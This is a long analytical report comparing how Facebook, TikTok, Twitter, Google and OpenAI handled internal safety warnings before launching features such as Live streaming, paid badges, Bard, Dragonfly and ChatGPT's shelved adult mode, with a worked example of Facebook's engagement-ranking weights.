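|---|---|---|
| Reporting tools for suicidal broadcasts | March 2017 | Yes, with some design work |
| 3,000 more reviewers | Announced May 2017 | Partly, since hiring and training take time |
| Loss of Live after one serious offence | May 2019 | Yes, using existing records of violations |
| One-click reports of violence or terrorism | By June 2019 | Yes |
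| Detection of a shooting in about 12 seconds | By June 2019 | Doubtful |
| Minimum account age and follower count | June 2024 | Yes |

It is less clear that Facebook could have detected livestreamed violence in 2016, because the technology was changing quickly. Zuckerberg said in November 2018 that advances in AI had only recently made it possible to find harmful content before users reported it. Much of the footage that Facebook later used for training probably existed in 2016, but collecting it would have required someone to foresee a livestreamed mass shooting.

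The feasible measures would not necessarily have stopped the worst abuses. The one-strike rule affects only people Facebook has already caught, and neither of Rosen's posts mentions an earlier violation by the Christchurch gunman. A minimum account age stops someone who creates an account to broadcast a crime, but not a killer who has used Facebook for years. It also stops a new user from broadcasting a police shooting they witness. These controls would more plausibly have reduced the number of violent broadcasts than prevented any particular one. Sarah T. Roberts, an academic who studies content moderation, had repeatedly proposed vetting users before giving them features like livestreaming. She told Type Investigations in 2020 that companies never seriously discussed the idea.

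Facebook also considered and rejected a broadcast delay of the kind television stations sometimes use. Rosen argued that there were too many broadcasts for a delay to help, and that it would slow down user reports and so delay emergency services. This objection was reasonable in March 2019 because, by Facebook's account, no viewer reported the Christchurch video in 17 minutes, so a delay of a few seconds would have achieved nothing unless software could recognise the attack. Within months, the case for a delay was stronger, because software could recognise an attack in about 12 seconds and a slightly longer delay could in principle have stopped a shooting from reaching viewers. The objection about slower reports would still apply.

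### What Utah alleges about TikTok LIVE

TikTok introduced LIVE in 2019, along with virtual gifts that viewers buy for broadcasters, who can exchange them for money. Utah sued the company in June 2024, accusing it of profiting from the sexual exploitation of children and keeping about half of what viewers spent. The Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Notice of Filing of Less-Redacted, Public Complaint* (2025) made more of the complaint public after a judge refused some of TikTok's requests for secrecy. The complaint quotes internal studies and chats at length, but its claims are allegations, and Utah's lawyers chose the quotations.

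According to Utah, an internal investigation called Project Meramec found that 112,000 users aged 13 to 15 had hosted LIVE sessions in January 2022, when the minimum age was 16. Many of them had received direct messages from adults. The figure is in the Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Unsealed Redaction Highlights* (2025), a list of newly public passages. In its introduction to the complaint, the state refers to "hundreds of thousands" of children that age, but the only precise figure it gives is 112,000. Staff also noted that LIVE's recommender system favoured broadcasts that attracted gifts, which encouraged sexual content.

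Some employees had proposed restrictions before that investigation. In June 2021 a senior employee wrote that TikTok had "very limited options to protect minors from live content". The employee argued that TikTok should consider blocking all 13- to 15-year-olds from watching LIVE until it had a reliable way to filter broadcasts. Utah believes TikTok never did this. In December 2021 company leaders suggested a "much much higher bar" for access to LIVE.

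In a February 2022 chat, TikTok employees disagreed about how far the company could go in restricting LIVE. One called it "irresponsible" to expect people to use LIVE wisely. Another doubted that the company would accept more limits, because LIVE was "such a huge part of the strategy for the platform". In another message, an employee argued for restricting access when the available signals suggested abuse was more likely, as long as the limits did not "strangle the product's ability to grow". Utah presents the exchange as an admission that TikTok put profit above safety, though this employee was looking for a compromise that treated growth as a fixed requirement.

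TikTok replied that the complaint used cherry-picked, misleading quotations and outdated documents, according to KSL's *Utah accuses TikTok of knowing about risks to children*. The full chat partly supports this reply because it is less damning than Utah's description of it. More context seems less likely to make the figure of 112,000 underage hosts in one month reassuring.

In April 2022 Forbes reported that viewers were paying teenagers for sexual acts on TikTok LIVE. Shortly before publication, a TikTok employee had written, "I think it's the story we've been waiting for." In May TikTok counted 384,833 hosts aged 16 or 17, and about six months later it raised the minimum age for hosts from 16 to 18. The complaint cannot show whether staff findings or bad publicity persuaded the company, because they arrived so close together. Utah argues that the change did little because TikTok could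 not reliably tell how old its users were.

All these findings date from after TikTok released LIVE in 2019, so none is an internal pre-launch warning. The earliest advice in the complaint came shortly after the launch, when outside safety experts convened by TikTok warned that livestreaming could inspire "atrocious acts" in front of an audience. Utah says TikTok's product team was "unwilling to consider" their proposal for a seven-second broadcast delay. The complaint does record one earlier warning, about virtual gifts. In September 2018 a father told TikTok that users had induced his ten-year-old daughter to spend more than $10,000 on gifts, and that he believed adults were targeting children for money. But he was a customer, not an employee or appointed adviser, so his warning was not internal.

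The findings are relevant to later launches because TikTok kept expanding LIVE. It announced paid subscriptions to LIVE broadcasters in May 2022, the same month it presented Project Meramec's results at an internal safety meeting. The complaint does not quote anyone citing the findings to object to subscriptions. By then, restricting LIVE would have meant taking a profitable service away from existing users, which is usually harder than adding a restriction before release.

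*TikTok staff raised child safety alarms* (McQue, October 2026) quotes a TikTok executive who had been "fighting about fixing this for months" with colleagues who did not think the harms were severe enough. If that account is accurate, the colleagues had heard the warning but disagreed about how serious it was.

TikTok now requires people to be at least 18 to host a LIVE session or send gifts, which is stricter than its rules in 2019. In July 2026 Restream, a company that sells livestreaming software, also listed a minimum of 1,000 followers, which may vary by region. Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026) records that TikTok then scheduled new Community Guidelines for 24 September 2026. The follower minimum keeps out new accounts, but a popular 15-year-old can easily meet it. Utah alleges that TikTok let the dancer Charli D'Amelio broadcast to a huge audience at 15, before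 it raised the age limit.

### What unnamed sources can establish

The reporting on Facebook Live is strongest on the order of events. The Journal and Type Investigations both described a rushed launch under competitive pressure. Stamos let reporters use his name, and Rosen, who had good reason to defend the company, acknowledged the problems that followed. These accounts are unlikely to all be wrong.

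The evidence for the reported advice to delay is much weaker. Type Investigations knew its source's identity and could judge what that person was in a position to know, but readers cannot. The source may have belonged to one of the teams whose advice the company rejected. The article appeared in 2020, four years after the launch and a year after Christchurch, and by then a general worry from 2016 could easily have come to seem like a prediction. Stamos said on the record that Facebook executives sometimes ignored the company's safety staff when making decisions. That makes the story more believable, but he was not speaking specifically about Live.

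Even if the source is right, the article leaves out what harm the teams predicted, how long a delay they wanted, and who turned them down. Zuckerberg may have considered their argument and rejected it, or a manager below him may never have passed it on. Without a stated harm, the advice does not quite meet the definition of an internal warning. Nobody can judge whether Facebook gave it too little weight unless they know why it was rejected. The leaked document on Christchurch does not help, because it concerns what Facebook did after the attack. A message from early 2016 in which safety staff explained why they wanted a delay, with a reply from whoever refused, would answer most of these questions.

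## Four launches compared through leaked memos and insider accounts

A dated pre-launch warning is available for Twitter Blue, but not for Facebook Live. In November 2022, Twitter's trust and safety team wrote seven pages on how people would abuse the company's new paid badges and presented them to the people in charge. Twitter launched the badges eight days after the warning. Google released its chatbot Bard in March 2023, although two of its reviewers had reportedly recommended against it.

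In the other two cases, Google gave up Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and OpenAI shelved an "adult mode" that would have let ChatGPT write erotica. Staff or appointed advisers warned their companies internally in all four cases, so comparing them may suggest what it takes, besides a warning, to stop a launch.

### Twitter Blue

Elon Musk took over Twitter in late October 2022. Until then, the company had given blue check marks to more than 420,000 notable accounts whose identity it had confirmed, such as those of politicians, brands and emergency services. Musk thought this divided users into two classes and wanted to sell the badge to anyone who subscribed to Twitter Blue, a small existing service. Mac and Conger (2024), in *How Elon Musk Got Tangled Up in Blue*, reported that he gave Esther Crawford, a director of product management, ten days to relaunch it, and that she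 risked losing her job if it wasn't ready by 7 November. Their account comes from a book based on internal documents, recordings and more than 100 interviews.

On 31 October, Crawford's team showed Musk a design intended as a safeguard, in which existing holders kept their blue badges and paying subscribers got white ones. The team mocked up one tweet from the real @JoeBiden urging people to vote, and another from a subscriber called @JoeB1den saying he was "starting nuclear war with Russia". David Sacks, a venture capitalist helping with the takeover, wrote that the white badge "feels like a second-class citizen" and would put people off buying, and Musk vetoed the design.

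The trust and safety team circulated its memo the next day. *Elon only trusts Elon*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, which obtained the memo, quotes the risks the team labelled "P0", its highest category. Scammers would pay for a badge "where their upside exceeds the cost", and people would impersonate world leaders, advertisers, election officials and other prominent users. The team said this would be hard to control because selling the badge would remove a signal staff used to enforce the rules against impersonation, and Twitter had no automated way to remove a badge from an account.

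When the memo circulated, Musk was considering a price of $99 a year. He then announced $8 a month. The yearly cost is almost the same, but someone who needed a badge for a single afternoon would now pay $8 instead of $99. By the team's reasoning about scammers, this made abuse much more attractive. Platformer places the change after the memo, but Mac and Conger date Musk's announcement to 1 November, the day the memo circulated, so he may not have seen the warning when he set the price.

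The team presented the memo to Crawford, and Platformer's sources said Musk and his lawyer, Alex Spiro, also received a briefing. Crawford seemed sympathetic but refused any change that would delay the launch. The company accepted only a few proposals, including one to keep some high-profile accounts verified with a separate "official" badge. Musk said he would give this badge to government bodies "of significance", without defining the phrase, and later dropped the effort.

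Staff won one short delay. The deadline fell on the day before the US midterm elections, and an FBI agent had asked Twitter whether people impersonating officials could get verified. An employee asked on a companywide Slack channel why Twitter was making such a risky change at that time. Crawford had learned that Musk would accept a challenge only in private, so she raised the issue with him privately the weekend before the vote. "Do you want to be blamed for the outcome of this election?" she asked. Musk had not realised that the election was two days away, although her team had been warning him about the date since the project began. He agreed to wait until 9 November.

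On launch day Musk predicted a wave of impostors and scammers, comparing it to a "zombie attack" in the film *World War Z*, so he accepted the memo's central prediction but disagreed about how much it mattered. When an engineer asked what kind of incident would justify restoring a label, he suggested death or serious injury, then settled on something "beyond annoyance or mild confusion". Some of his staff did fear death or serious injury. While Musk was out of the room, a company lawyer, Christian Dowell, said that a harasser with a badge might send armed police to somebody's home and that "somebody could die". Blue had already been live for a few hours, so this was not a pre-launch warning, but it suggests that Musk heard a milder version of his employees' fears than they shared with one another.

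More than 78,000 people had signed up by that evening. Impostors posed as Nintendo and as Kari Lake, a candidate for governor of Arizona. The fake Lake account conceded defeat while officials were still counting votes. Another fake account announced that the drug company Eli Lilly was giving away insulin, and Twitter took six hours to remove the tweet. On 10 November major advertisers threatened to leave Twitter, which got 90 percent of its revenue from advertising. Musk told an engineer, "Turn it off." According to Mac and Conger, Twitter made the service available again a month later.

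Musk clearly discounted the warning. The team had named the likely abusers and their victims, and he had heard the warning and already rejected a design that would have made impostors easier to spot. His approach had some logic, since a company can switch off a badge in a day, and he said he wanted to react to real problems rather than fear ones that might never happen. But the threat to revenue changed his mind. Impostors were not the only cause of that threat. General Motors first cited the elections as its reason for pausing its advertising, and GroupM, the largest media-buying agency, pointed to the departure of senior security and safety staff.

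### Bard

Google had once judged a similar chatbot, Meena, too risky to release. It announced Meena in 2020 but then held it back, three people told the New York Times for an article that Communications Today also ran, as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) describes how Google's whole agenda changed in nine days, after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, decided to ready a set of AI products immediately.

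Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had to persuade the Advanced Technology Review Council, the executives who discussed the safety of such products. Jen Gennai, who directed the company's Responsible Innovation group, attended the meeting. In a recording that the Times reviewed, she recalled Walker telling the executives, "This is the company priority" and "Let's get in line." Some of them still said they would keep to safety standards.

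Gennai then prepared her own group for compromise. Google scored products in several categories before release. She said that child safety still had to score 100 percent, but that 80 or 85 percent might be enough for "fairness", meaning the reduction of bias. This account comes from *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation that ran in Insurance Journal and drew on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers.

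Google asked about 80,000 employees to try Bard before the launch, according to Futurism's *AI ethics has taken a back seat*. One called it "a pathological liar". Another found that its instructions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third said its scuba diving advice would probably cause serious injury or death. In February 2023 an employee wrote to an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

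These comments are vivid but hard to weigh. People can read a message without agreeing with it, and the reporters had no count of the testers who thought Bard was good enough. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had made sufficient checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. The danger of a false answer about scuba diving also depends on how willing divers are to trust it. But the testers gave concrete examples, unlike the OpenAI staff who found the GPT-4o update slightly "off".

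The formal review is more important because the reviewers' job was to judge the product. Gennai's team had already recorded that chatbots could spread false information, harm users who became attached to them and help people harass others on a large scale. In March, two of the team's reviewers submitted their evaluation of Bard and recommended blocking its release, according to two people familiar with the process. The same people said Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks.

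Gennai disputes this. She told the Times that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She said that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether to proceed. She also told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had sent the resulting analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with better safeguards and disclaimers.

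The two versions have much in common. Gennai does not deny changing the document, and her explanation would account for the missing recommendation. If she is right about the rules, the reviewers had exceeded their role. But removing their conclusion could still have kept senior leaders from learning that the people who had examined Bard for the company thought it unready. A list of risks doesn't convey that judgment. Neither news report establishes whether those leaders learned of the recommendation some other way.

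Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these internal debates. If so, the warnings changed how Google launched Bard but not when. Employees, however, told Bloomberg that leaders chose the word "experiment" in the months after ChatGPT appeared because they hoped the public would forgive an experiment's faults. Both explanations may be partly true. Google did restrict access at first, opening Bard to only some users on 21 March.

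Bard's launch is a less clear case of discounting than the decision about Blue, because both news reports appeared within about a month of the launch and neither describes anyone injured by Bard's advice. The stronger criticism is that Google decided how much weight to give its reviewers' findings before reading them. Bloomberg's sources said that safety staff had been told not to get in the way of the new AI tools, and two employees said that ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary for most products.

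### Dragonfly

Google ran a censored search engine in China from 2006 until 2010, when it withdrew over censorship and hacking. Pichai wanted to return with Dragonfly, a search app that would block terms such as "human rights" and "student protest" and link each person's searches to a phone number. Censorship was part of the app's intended use. The misuse risk was that the authorities could use the search records to find and punish people.

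Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who had spent 14 years at Google, began work on the privacy review in January 2017. The next month he learned that the system would depend on a Chinese partner with data centres probably in Beijing or Shanghai. Zunger told the executives in charge that people could be interrogated or detained for searching for banned information. He described the episode on the record in The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018), which also included accounts from three anonymous employees.

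According to Zunger, Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China, wanted the review to be a formality. When he was told that the privacy and security teams planned to check whether Chinese users would control their own data, Beaumont replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions." The teams, which had six to eight people between them, still wrote a report of more than a dozen pages. They concluded that Google would have to operate as part of the state's surveillance system, and would find it difficult or impossible to resist government requests or even tell users how their data might be used.

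Zunger planned to present the report to Pichai at a meeting that the company repeatedly postponed. The meeting took place in late June 2017, but nobody told Zunger or the security staff, so they missed it. He believed someone had left them out deliberately. He had already decided to take a job elsewhere and does not know what happened to the report.

Google rejected this account in a statement that appears in MacSurfer's *Google excluded privacy team from Dragonfly China project, report says*. The company described Dragonfly as exploratory and said that many privacy and security engineers had advised on it. It also said that any launch would depend on a full, final privacy review, a stage the project had never reached. Heather Adkins, a director of security and privacy at Google, wrote that she "saw no sidelining whatsoever". She was speaking of her own experience, so she and Zunger may have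 seen different parts of the project. But Google's point about the final review doesn't address Zunger's complaint that executives had kept reviewers away from the early decisions. By the time of a final review, the partner and the location of the data would have been hard to change.

The warnings had no visible effect for more than a year. In August 2018 The Intercept revealed the project, which only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees had known about. About 1,400 employees signed a letter demanding to know what they were building and to take part in ethical reviews, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Google employees protest secret work on censored search engine for China* (2018). Other employees favoured returning to China, because leaving in protest had done little to change Beijing's policy. Fourteen human rights groups and a bipartisan group of US senators also criticised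 the plan.

The privacy team also learned from the press that Dragonfly's engineers had been collecting the searches that people in China typed into 265.com, a web directory Google owned, to work out which results to censor. Company procedure required privacy staff to review this kind of analysis, but nobody had asked them to. Members of the team confronted the executives responsible, who then stopped the engineers from using the data. The engineers had to use Chinese-language searches from countries such as the United States and Malaysia instead, which were too different from searches in China to be of much use. *Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation* (The Intercept, 2018) cites two sources who said the dispute had effectively ended work on the search engine.

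A long report about arrests and surveillance had not stopped the project. The privacy team succeeded with a complaint about an unauthorised use of data, which cut the engineers off from something they needed. Executives could act on the complaint just by following their own procedure, whereas acting on the report would have meant giving up a goal they cared about. The team could make the complaint only because somebody had leaked the information.

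The dispute was only part of the cause. Managers had told Dragonfly's staff that the main barrier to launch was the trade war between the United States and China, which had slowed talks with the Chinese officials whose approval Google needed. In a December 2018 message obtained by The Intercept (2019), Caesar Sengupta, an executive on the project, wrote that there were "no plans to launch". He also reminded staff that managers had said in July, before the leak, that they could not make much progress "right now". At a meeting that July, however, Google's search chief had told engineers to have the product ready for quick deployment. Dragonfly seems to have been waiting for a political opening when the protests began, which made it easier to abandon.

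Employees who distrusted Sengupta's assurance counted more than 400 changes to the related code in January and February 2019, though colleagues familiar with the project said these might be people finishing old tasks. In July, Google vice president Karan Bhatia told a Senate hearing that the company had "terminated" Dragonfly. When BuzzFeed News asked whether that ruled out a censored app in future, a spokesperson said only that Google had no such plans (*A Google VP Told The US Senate…*, 2019). Amnesty International's *Google must fully commit to never censor search in China* (2019) gave much of the credit to campaigning by employees and rights groups, but Amnesty had run part of that campaign and was not a neutral judge.

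### OpenAI's adult mode

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults, without telling his employees beforehand. Hours earlier the company had introduced a panel of outside specialists. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) said they would "advise us, pose questions" and help describe healthy uses of AI, but gave them no authority to block decisions. Altman had also suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

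OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026. All eight members opposed it, as Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* also reported. They argued that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access the erotica. One member, thinking of people who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

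Data on OpenAI's planned age-estimation software supported the council's second objection. The software had at times mistaken minors for adults in about 12 percent of cases. At that rate, it would classify about 12 million of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly underage users as adults. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) puts the rate nearer 10 percent and describes it as the share of all users misclassified. The figures may come from different tests, and OpenAI could have improved the software before launch. But with so many young users, even a much lower error rate would have exposed many of them.

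Employees also raised concerns about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material and the displacement of real relationships. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when engineers used sexually explicit data to reverse this, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out.

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who led product policy, in early January. Sources told the Journal that she had doubted the company could block child-exploitation content and keep adult material away from minors. They also said that OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said her departure was "not related to any issue she raised", according to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026).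 No public evidence settles why she was fired, so her case doesn't show that OpenAI punished people for warnings. But her departure removed a senior internal opponent of the plan shortly before the company shelved it.

OpenAI first scheduled adult mode for December 2025, then for the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again without a new date, saying it wanted to concentrate on other products but the feature was still coming. On 26 March it confirmed that it had put the plan on hold indefinitely. The company wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

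By then investors had objected too. Two people told the Financial Times that some investors could not see why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web thought this objection might have been decisive. That is plausible, because the council's unanimous opposition in January had not changed the plan, and OpenAI was cutting other side projects that week, including its video app, Sora. But the earlier warnings probably contributed to the investors' objection. OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and advisers who predicted more harm of that kind were also predicting more lawsuits.

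OpenAI has not revived the plan since. The Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that adult mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT's restrictions on erotic requests remained.

### Why two plans stopped

Neither the quality of the warnings nor access to the decision-maker explains the difference. Twitter's memo was at least as specific as anything the OpenAI council is known to have said, and it reached the right people before launch. Musk spent hours in a room with his critics, while Zunger never got to present his report to Pichai.

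Objectors to the two plans that were stopped had allies who could withhold something the company needed. OpenAI wanted its investors' money and goodwill. Google needed its engineers, some of whom resigned partly over Dragonfly. It also could not launch without the Chinese government, which held up the project though it was not allied with the protesters. Twitter's advertisers had similar power but used it only after Blue went live. Within a day, they got the result that the trust and safety team had sought unsuccessfully for a week. Bard's reviewers had no comparable support, and the public learned of their recommendation only after the release.

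Secrecy and speed both affect whether such allies appear in time. Zunger thought the tight restrictions on Dragonfly were meant to prevent internal objections, and one Google source said Beaumont wanted most people to find out on launch day. Twitter hardly needed secrecy, because it built Blue in less than two weeks. Adult mode was public from the start and had five months of delays, which gave opponents inside and outside the company time to organise.

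The launches also differed in how much the companies stood to lose by waiting. Musk wanted subscription revenue quickly, and when he did agree to wait, it was for two days. Google feared for its search business. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, expressed the general mood of early 2023 in an internal email, where he called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about problems the company could fix later. Dragonfly, by contrast, could not launch until the trade talks improved anyway, and investors saw little to gain from erotica.

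Google's history gives the best evidence that the cost of holding a product back matters. The company held back Meena in 2020 but released Bard, a similar product that raised similar concerns, in 2023. The technology and some of the people had changed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the most obvious difference is that a successful competitor had arrived. Still, a high cost does not make a launch inevitable. OpenAI later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a far more important product than adult mode, over safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

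### What four chosen cases cannot prove

In both of the stopped plans, the people who gave warnings had allies and delay cost the company little, so these cases cannot show which factor mattered more. Investors might have said nothing about adult mode if it had promised billions in revenue, and Google might have delayed Dragonfly for years even if nobody had protested. A case in which powerful outsiders opposed a very profitable launch would be more informative than another like these. The even split between launches and stopped plans results only from the choice of cases, so it is not evidence of how often companies listen.

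Stopping a launch shows that objectors had influence, but not whether they were right. Impostors did flood Twitter, so the trust and safety team was right. Because Dragonfly and adult mode were stopped, nobody can check in the same way whether Dragonfly would have led to arrests or adult mode to suicides, and some of those warnings could have been false alarms.

The reasons given for stopping are also less reliable than the dates. Campaigners have reason to exaggerate their part in a victory, and a company may prefer to say it wants more research than to admit its investors were nervous. The table's entries on cost and allies therefore involve more judgement than those on timing and outcome.

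| | Twitter Blue | Bard | Dragonfly | Adult mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Specificity of the warning** | High: scams and impersonation, with likely victims named | Mixed: from dangerous advice to general complaints about quality | High: detention of users and state access to search records | High: emotional dependence and access by minors |
| **Timing** | Eight days before launch | February and March 2023, shortly before launch | From early 2017, about two years before the planned launch | After the public announcement, during development |
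| **Access to the decider** | Direct | Through a manager who changed the evaluation | Reviewers missed the key meeting with the chief executive | Council briefed after the company had decided to proceed |
| **Allies outside the team before launch** | FBI questions about the election; advertisers acted only afterwards | Many staff testers; no known outside allies | Staff across Google, rights groups and senators | Other staff and some investors |
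| **Cost of delay to the company** | High in Musk's view | High, because of ChatGPT | Low while Chinese approval was pending | Low, with little expected revenue |
| **Outcome** | Launched 9 November 2022, suspended the next day, back a month later | Limited release on 21 March 2023 | Shelved in December 2018; "terminated" by July 2019 | Shelved in March 2026; no launch date by September 2026 |

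## What leaked research and court records show about recommender systems

Companies rarely have a clear point at which to reverse a change to a recommender system, which selects what each user sees, because engineers adjust it continually and any harm builds up over a huge number of small choices. By contrast, Twitter could switch off its paid badges a day after launching them. Employees at Facebook and YouTube often warned about their companies' recommenders, but usually after the change they criticised had taken effect.

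### How a recommender ranks posts

Social networks commonly rank posts by predicted engagement, such as likes, comments and shares. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* explains the formula that Twitter published. Software estimates the probability that a user will respond to a tweet in each of several ways, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results. Tweets with higher totals appear higher in the feed. Twitter chooses the weights, so it can change what people see even if their behavior stays the same.

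Facebook chose new weights for early 2018. A like counted for 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text for 5, and a substantial comment for 30, as Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reported for CNN from leaked documents. Suppose the software has to choose between a friend's holiday photo and a post attacking a political party, with these invented probabilities:

| | Holiday photo | Political attack |
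|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 8% |
| Chance of an emoji reaction | 2% | 6% |
| Chance of a substantial comment | 1% | 5% |
| Score if every response counts for 1 point | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Score with Facebook's 2018 weights | 0.60 | 1.88 |

With equal weights, the photo ranks first. With Facebook's weights, the photo scores (0.20 × 1) + (0.02 × 5) + (0.01 × 30) = 0.60, and the attack scores (0.08 × 1) + (0.06 × 5) + (0.05 × 30) = 1.88. The attack scores about three times as high as the photo, mostly because of comments, which count the same whether they are insulting or kind.

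Facebook also multiplied the points by a figure for how close the people involved were. If only strangers responded to the attack, the multiplier would be 0.3 and its score would be 0.56, just below the photo's. If members of the same group responded, the multiplier would be 0.5 and the attack would still rank above the photo, with 0.94. Facebook's actual ranking used many more signals, but the example shows how a formula can favour a divisive post without anyone intending it.

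People do not necessarily want the content they respond to. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a study of Twitter, found that users did not prefer the political tweets its algorithm selected for them. Ranking by users' stated preferences reduced angry and partisan content but risked showing people more of what they already agreed with.

### Gradual harm and measured costs

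The Eli Lilly account on Twitter was obviously fake, but nobody can prove that a ranking formula made a particular Facebook user angrier. Researchers have to compare large numbers of people, and their results usually leave room for other explanations, such as an election.

A fix's harm to the business is much easier to measure than its benefit to society, because an A/B test can show how many comments or daily users the company would lose. A manager then has to weigh a precise loss against an uncertain benefit, most of which will never appear in the company's own figures.

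The timing of warnings is also less clear for a recommender than for a new product. Criticism of a recommender already in use comes too late to be a pre-launch warning about that system, but it can be a pre-launch warning about the next expansion. Fixes are also changes that need approval, so managers who discount a concern about a recommender tend to do so by refusing or weakening a fix.

### Facebook's research on extremist groups

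In 2016 Monica Lee, a sociologist and researcher at Facebook, found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups on the site. She reported in a presentation that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools", mainly the "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover" features. Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) made the finding public in a Wall Street Journal investigation, *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*.

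The figure is hard to interpret alone because the article gives no equivalent for ordinary groups. If recommendations also produced 64 percent of joins to gardening groups, the tools were not favouring extremists. Some people would also have found the extremist groups anyway. Even so, Facebook was introducing people to these groups, and it could have stopped recommending them without deleting anything.

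Over the next two years, Chris Cox, Facebook's chief product officer, championed work on polarisation by a task force called Common Ground and by new "Integrity Teams". Their ideas included recommending a wider range of groups and letting moderators move a heated argument into a temporary subgroup. Common Ground admitted that some of its proposals were "antigrowth" and would require Facebook to "take a moral stance".

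Significant changes of this kind needed approval from engineering managers and from the policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments. Employees nicknamed the process "Eat Your Veggies". Lindsey Shepard, who helped set it up, said it arose from a reasonable concern that engineers might let their politics influence the site. If the departments could not agree, the question went to Mark Zuckerberg. Facebook had a review process that could block changes, but in this case it was blocking safety measures.

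One proposal at Facebook, Sparing Sharing, would have reduced hyperactive users' influence on ranking. Someone who responded to 1,500 posts had more influence than someone who responded to 15. The most active accounts were far more partisan than average, and some behaved like bots or like several people working in shifts. Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, reportedly objected that the change could hurt a Girl Scout troop promoting its cookies. He later said he did not remember that example but had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followings.

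Zuckerberg heard both sides in a short meeting. According to people briefed on it, he approved the change with its weighting cut by 80 percent and asked staff not to bring him something like that again. Carlos Gomez Uribe, whose team had championed the proposal, left within the year.

Kaplan also objected on political grounds. The far right in the United States had a larger network of accounts and publishers than the far left, so even a rule against clickbait affected conservatives more. Facebook was already accused of bias against them. The concern was legitimate, although a rule can affect one side more without being unfair to it, and Uribe said his proposals had the opposite effect in other countries. Kaplan told the Journal that he had approved some changes and was trying to bring "discipline, rigor and responsibility" to the process.

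Facebook then redesigned its app around groups in 2019, and Zuckerberg called them the new "heart of the app" (Horwitz, 2021, *Facebook Knew Calls for Violence Plagued ‘Groups,’ Now Plans Overhaul*). Lee's finding came after the recommendation tools launched but three years before the redesign, so it was an early warning for the redesign. Zuckerberg said at the time that Facebook had spent six months making sure it made the shift responsibly. The company later said it had fixed the recommendation problems.

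In August 2020, Facebook's data scientists told executives that about 70 of the 100 most active American civic groups were unfit to recommend, for reasons such as hate, misinformation and harassment. Facebook may not have still been recommending them, since groups could also grow through mass invitations. The data scientists asked for measures to slow the groups' growth. Policy staff balked at acting against prominent conservative groups, and other managers asked how the restrictions would affect growth.

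Facebook banned some groups, and before the November election it temporarily stopped recommending political ones and capped invitations. But after the vote, a group called "Stop the Steal" gained 361,000 members in less than 24 hours without any promotion from Facebook's algorithms. Facebook permanently stopped recommending civic and health groups only after the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. At that point it also made administrators of groups with a record of violations approve more posts, a step staff had recommended the previous August.

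Guy Rosen, the vice president responsible for integrity, denied that the changes were an admission that earlier rules had been too loose. He said someone looking at groups several years earlier might not have seen the same behaviour, but Lee had seen something very similar in Germany in 2016.

Objections that employees posted on the day of the riot are much weaker evidence than the August presentation, which was written before the outcome was known. One employee wrote, "We've been fueling this fire for a long time" (Riley, 2021, *In internal messages, Facebook staff faulted company over Jan. 6 insurrection*). But Facebook's review found that few people, including its crisis managers, had expected violence that day. The company said it had adjusted its measures in response to activity on the site and information from law enforcement.

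### The 2018 ranking change

The weights in the worked example came from a Facebook system called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. When Zuckerberg announced it in January 2018, he said that interacting with friends and family was better for people than passively watching videos, and that he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. According to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), the company also made the change because likes, comments and reshares had declined through 2017, and it feared that people might eventually leave.

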